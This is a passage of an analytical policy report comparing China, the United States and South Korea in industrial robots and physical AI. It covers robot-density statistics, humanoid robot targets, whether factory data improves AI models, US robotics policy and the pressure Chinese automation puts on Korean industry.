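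Equipment ties customers to a supplier for longer than models do, since a data centre's owner expects to use its chips for years. The United States has the advantage in equipment because Huawei cannot make enough AI chips even for China. Chinese developers can therefore offer foreign buyers a free model, but often not the machines to run it. Selling the machines does not secure customers for American models, though, because Nvidia's chips run Qwen equally well. A buyer in Qatar could use them for either, unless the terms of sale forbid it.

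## Factories and robots

China's factories could give it an advantage in physical AI, the kind that controls machines, even if American companies keep their lead in language models. Beniamino Irdi describes two paths for AI in the German Marshall Fund's *The AI Race Enters the Physical World*. On the first, developers train language models on ever more text, code and images. On the second, which is less mature, they build systems that learn from sensors how to act in the physical world. Irdi thinks the United States leads on the first and China is ahead in building the base for the second.

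### A welding robot that repeats and one that adjusts

Most factory automation does not need AI. An engineer programs an ordinary welding robot by moving its arm to a series of points along a joint, setting the speed and electric current, and saving the path. The robot then repeats that path. Clamps hold every part in the same place, so the robot does not need to sense where the part is. If a panel sits three millimetres too far to the left, the robot welds three millimetres to the right of the joint without detecting the error.

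A welding robot with physical AI first takes a camera image or laser scan of each part. A trained model finds the joint, estimates the gap's width and chooses the path, speed and current. The factory can then use simpler clamps and switch between products without reprogramming every movement.

Some robots fall between these two. They follow the joint with a sensor and correct their path by a fixed formula, so they adjust to each part without learning. Engineers used such robots long before the current AI wave. A reasonable test for physical AI is whether a trained model helps decide how the machine moves. A camera that only inspects finished welds fails this test, although a manager would rightly report it as AI use in a survey.

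### Robots in operation and robots per worker

The standard robot figures come from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR). Popa (2026), in *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'*, notes that the IFR represents robot makers, among others, and that its president works for one, so it has an interest in presenting robots as a success. The IFR's latest installation figures are in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, and Interempresas' *La densidad de robots es mayor en Corea del Sur* reports the number of robots per worker. CSIS gives the number of robots in operation in China and the United States in 2024. South Korea's number can be calculated from its 8.4% share of the world total, given in the IFR's *Foreword WR 2025 Industrial Robots* (2025).

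| Industrial robots | China | United States | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| In operation, 2024 | 2.03 million | 394,000 | about 390,000 |
| Installed in 2025 | 354,000 | almost 38,500 | 30,000 |
| Per 10,000 manufacturing workers, 2025 | 193 | 323 | 1,066 |

China installed 59% of the world's new industrial robots in 2025, but it ranks only 19th in robots per worker. South Korea ranks first, with about as many robots as the United States and a far smaller workforce.

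Older comparisons often put China much higher. The IFR first gave China's 2024 density as 567 robots per 10,000 workers and then cut it to 166, a revision that The Robot Report covered in April 2026. The number of robots stayed at about 2 million, but the implied number of manufacturing workers rose from about 36 million to about 122 million. The current figure uses employment data from China's national economic census.

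Using the larger workforce figure also makes China seem to be automating more slowly. In 2025 it installed about 29 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers. The American rate was about the same, and the Korean rate was around 80, though many of the Korean robots probably replaced old ones. China's total is therefore high mainly because its manufacturing sector is so large. China is nevertheless catching up, as its robot density rose by 147% between 2020 and 2025. To reach the current American density, it would need about 3.9 million robots. That would take more than four years at the 2025 rate of installation, and longer once worn-out machines need replacing.

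None of these figures measures the use of AI. The IFR's data define an industrial robot as an automatically controlled, reprogrammable machine with several possible uses, according to bne IntelliNews' *New industrial robots installed per year* (2026). A welding robot that repeats a fixed path meets that definition, and so does one that adjusts its path. The numbers also come largely from suppliers, who may not know what software the customer added later. The IFR has to calculate the number of robots in operation because nobody counts them factory by factory.

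Industrial robot counts also leave out many machines that are more likely to use AI, such as warehouse vehicles that plan their own routes, which are classed as professional service robots. Companies worldwide bought almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, according to IFR's *Press Releases* (2026), and the largest group worked in transport and logistics.

### Humanoid robots

China's lead is widest in humanoid robots. It accounted for about 90% of world shipments in 2025, according to *Embodied AI*, an August 2026 article by Liz Wang for the business consultancy APCO.

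The Chinese government wants more than 10,000 humanoids and similar robots in regular use by the end of 2026, across more than 100 kinds of task. Shanghai subsidises up to 30% of the cost of some projects. 10,000 robots would be less than 3% of the number of ordinary industrial robots China installed in 2025.

The target is also a poor measure of how much useful work the robots do. It is part of a "real-world training initiative", so some of the robots will work partly to collect data for their developers. A robot in a training centre can count as deployed without replacing any labour or earning its owner any money.

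Much of the publicity about robots comes from displays. In July 2026 humanoids fought in a martial arts contest in Shenzhen. That April, one ran a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, faster than the human record and without a person controlling it. The previous year's winner needed human help and took more than two and a half hours. APCO argues that such events test prototypes under real conditions, and the improvement in running is impressive. But Irdi thinks a carefully scripted robot show that President Xi put on for the German chancellor reveals little about how ready the technology is.

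In factories, reliability matters more than speed. Suppose a humanoid robot moves a part every 20 seconds, or 1,440 parts in an eight-hour shift. If it succeeds 99% of the time, it fails about 14 times a shift. If a worker needs five minutes to fix each failure, that takes more than an hour of the worker's time. A success rate that looks excellent in a demonstration can therefore be too low for a production line, where an ordinary robot arm may do the same job at lower cost.

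China may also have too many humanoid robot producers. In RAND's sample of AI developers, about 53 Chinese companies (12% of the Chinese total) make humanoids, compared with about 15 in the United States. If the Chinese firms shared 10,000 orders equally, each would sell fewer than 200 robots, too few to pay for a specialised production line. Subsidies can keep weak producers in business for a while, as they did in the electric car industry.

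Demand for ordinary robots has also been unsteady in some newer markets. Popa reports that installations in China's food and drink industry fell by 37% in 2025 after rising by 86% the year before, and that textile makers installed 92% fewer. One good year is therefore a poor basis for a forecast, though neither fall shows that the robots failed.

### Do working robots produce better AI?

Many people expect China's factories to give it a lasting advantage because robots at work produce data. Developers use the data to improve their models, better models lead more factories to buy robots, and those robots produce more data. This is Luong's industrial loop applied to robots. Wang similarly describes Chinese policy as an effort to put robots into real workplaces to refine their software, cut costs and speed up adoption.

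This argument depends on robots producing useful data, and many of China's 2 million probably do not. A robot that repeats one weld 1,000 times records nearly the same movement each time. A developer learns more from a robot that handles parts in different positions, especially when it makes a mistake and a person corrects it. The robot also needs sensors, and someone has to store their data.

The data's owner must then be willing to share it, and many manufacturers fear exposing trade secrets. Big corporate groups can avoid this problem by pooling data from their own plants. This may favour China, where more than half of the AI developers in RAND's sample belong to diversified groups. South Korea's conglomerates could also pool their data. The Chinese state is also trying to create shared data through a national pilot base for embodied AI in Hangzhou and the large training platforms called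 for in the Five-Year Plan.

An invented example shows how recording and sharing can outweigh the number of robots:

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Robots in operation | 2,000,000 | 400,000 |
| Share that record useful data | 5% | 10% |
| Share of those whose owners pool the data | 10% | 40% |
| Robots that contribute to a shared model | 10,000 | 16,000 |

A country can have five times as many robots as another but less data to train on if a smaller share of its robots supply data. Those shares are unknown for China, the United States and South Korea, so the number of robots cannot show which country has the best data.

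Even shared data may not help much in another plant. A model trained to find the joint between two car panels can probably find similar joints at another carmaker, but the welding current that suits thin panels would be useless on the thick steel of a ship's hull. Factories also use different arms, grippers and cameras. China's mix is especially varied because foreign suppliers sold 45% of the robots installed there in 2025. Developers hope that one general model, trained on many kinds of robot, will need only a little local data for each new job. If that works, data from other plants will be much more useful than they are now.

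Simulation could replace some of the data. In a simulator, thousands of virtual robots can practise at once without breaking anything. A simulator can also easily produce pictures of joints in every position and light, which are most of what the welding robot needs to learn to find them. It is harder to simulate how molten metal behaves on a dirty or badly cut edge, so engineers must still make and test real welds. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) similarly argues that progress in robotics depends on combining good training data with large models, simulation and a better understanding of the physical world.

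China gains less from having the most robots as simulation becomes more capable. Simulators need a great deal of compute, which the United States has and China lacks.

Better models also may not lead to many more robots. Müller (2025), the IFR's head of statistics, explains in *World Robotics 2025* that only a small share of companies use robots. Small firms often lack the engineers to set up a robot and the cameras and equipment around it. They rely on specialist installers, called system integrators, who are often the bottleneck. Better models would help with this only if they made robots easier to install, not just more skilful.

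The argument is therefore strongest for a single company with many similar machines and the right to use all their data. It is still mostly unproven for a whole country. China's advantage in hardware is easier to see and does not depend on factories sharing data. Its electric car industry already makes batteries, sensors and motors in large numbers, and Wang thinks this lets Chinese companies build and test robots faster and more cheaply than most competitors.

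### American robotics policy

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a non-profit near Washington, set up a National Security Commission on Robotics for Advanced Manufacturing in March 2026. Despite its name, the commission is private. In its preliminary report on 13 October, SCSP (2026) found that the United States leads in robotics innovation but is not on track to lead in physical AI.

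This fits SCSP's earlier *Memorandum for President Trump on a National Robotics Strategy*, which said the United States had an edge in robot software and AI but was weaker at selling hardware, producing it at scale and getting companies to use it. It warned that the country could come to rely on China for robots and their parts, as it already did for commercial drones.

SCSP (2026) lists executives from Nvidia, AMD, General Motors and the robot maker Boston Dynamics among the commission's members. Their companies could gain from public support for robotics, which is a reason to read the commission's recommendations with some care. Still, the finding is plausible. The American car industry, the country's largest buyer of robots, installed 13,500 in 2025, according to IFR's *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026). The Chinese car industry installed 78,900.

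Federal policy is less developed on robots than on chips or data centres. The AI Action Plan recommended funding for robotics, but the manufacturing work in the Wilson Center's audit concerned chips. A bill in Congress would create a robotics commission with the power to obtain information from any federal agency. ITIF's *America Needs a National Robotics Strategy* (2026) says the commission would have two years to produce a final report on which to base a national strategy. The bill was still before Congress in June 2026, so the report is unlikely before mid-2028.

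The Commerce Department has also been considering tariffs on imported robots and industrial machinery. It opened an investigation in 2025 and had reached no official conclusion by June 2026, according to The Robot Report. Tariffs would protect American robot makers but raise prices for American factories, which need more robots for the country to catch up in using them.

Since the October report, the department's main steps on AI have been November's export packages and chip rule, neither of which puts robots into American factories. The private commission will publish its final recommendations in March 2027, so the administration can act on them long before an official commission could report.

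### What Chinese automation means for South Korea

South Korea tops the robot density ranking, and its factories have already automated many repetitive jobs. Its robot installations have stayed at around 31,000 a year since 2019. Much of the remaining work is irregular, so the next large gains probably depend on robots that use AI to adapt. Chinese manufacturers can still cut costs a great deal with ordinary robots. For the next few years, Korean companies may therefore face more pressure from Chinese automation without AI than from physical AI.

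Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) gives the clearest case, the Chinese car industry, where robot installations rose by 38% in 2025 to a record. That industry alone installed more than two and a half times as many robots as all of South Korea. The competition also reaches other markets, including Brazil, where Hyundai builds cars. Brazil's car industry installed 212% more robots in 2025, and the IFR thinks investment by Chinese carmakers was the most likely cause.

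Korean carmakers are responding with new factory investments, which the IFR expects to raise robot demand from 2027. Hyundai owns Boston Dynamics, so it can develop robots and test them in its own plants without asking another company for data. Korean companies have better access to Nvidia's chips than their Chinese rivals, which helps with simulation.

Shipbuilding may offer more scope for physical AI than car making. Workers assemble ships from large steel blocks that are often curved and rarely identical, so a robot that repeats a fixed path is of limited use. A robot that adjusts to each joint could do much more of the welding. Korean yards have long experience with complicated ships such as gas carriers, and their records of which welds failed would be valuable training data. But Chinese yards build more ships and will collect more data if they install such robots first.

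China's battery industry has the advantages of scale and price, and it also supplies the country's robot makers. Korean producers could benefit from American worries about depending on China, because an American robot company that wants to avoid Chinese parts will need another battery supplier, and South Korea is an obvious one.

The electronics industry is the largest buyer of robots in China, with 96,400 installed in 2025. This should make Chinese phones, appliances and components cheaper to assemble. Korean firms are safer from Chinese competition in advanced memory chips, where knowledge of the production process matters more than assembly robots. American export controls on chipmaking machines also slow Chinese chipmakers, although this protection depends on US government decisions.

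South Korea's smaller suppliers are likely to be its weak point. The country averages 1,066 robots per 10,000 workers, but many small workshops may have hardly any. Large firms will probably find it easiest to join the M.AX Alliance's factory projects, as they will in China's manufacturing plan. But a car's price includes the cost of parts from hundreds of smaller companies, so an advanced assembly plant will not protect Hyundai for long if its rivals' suppliers automate first.
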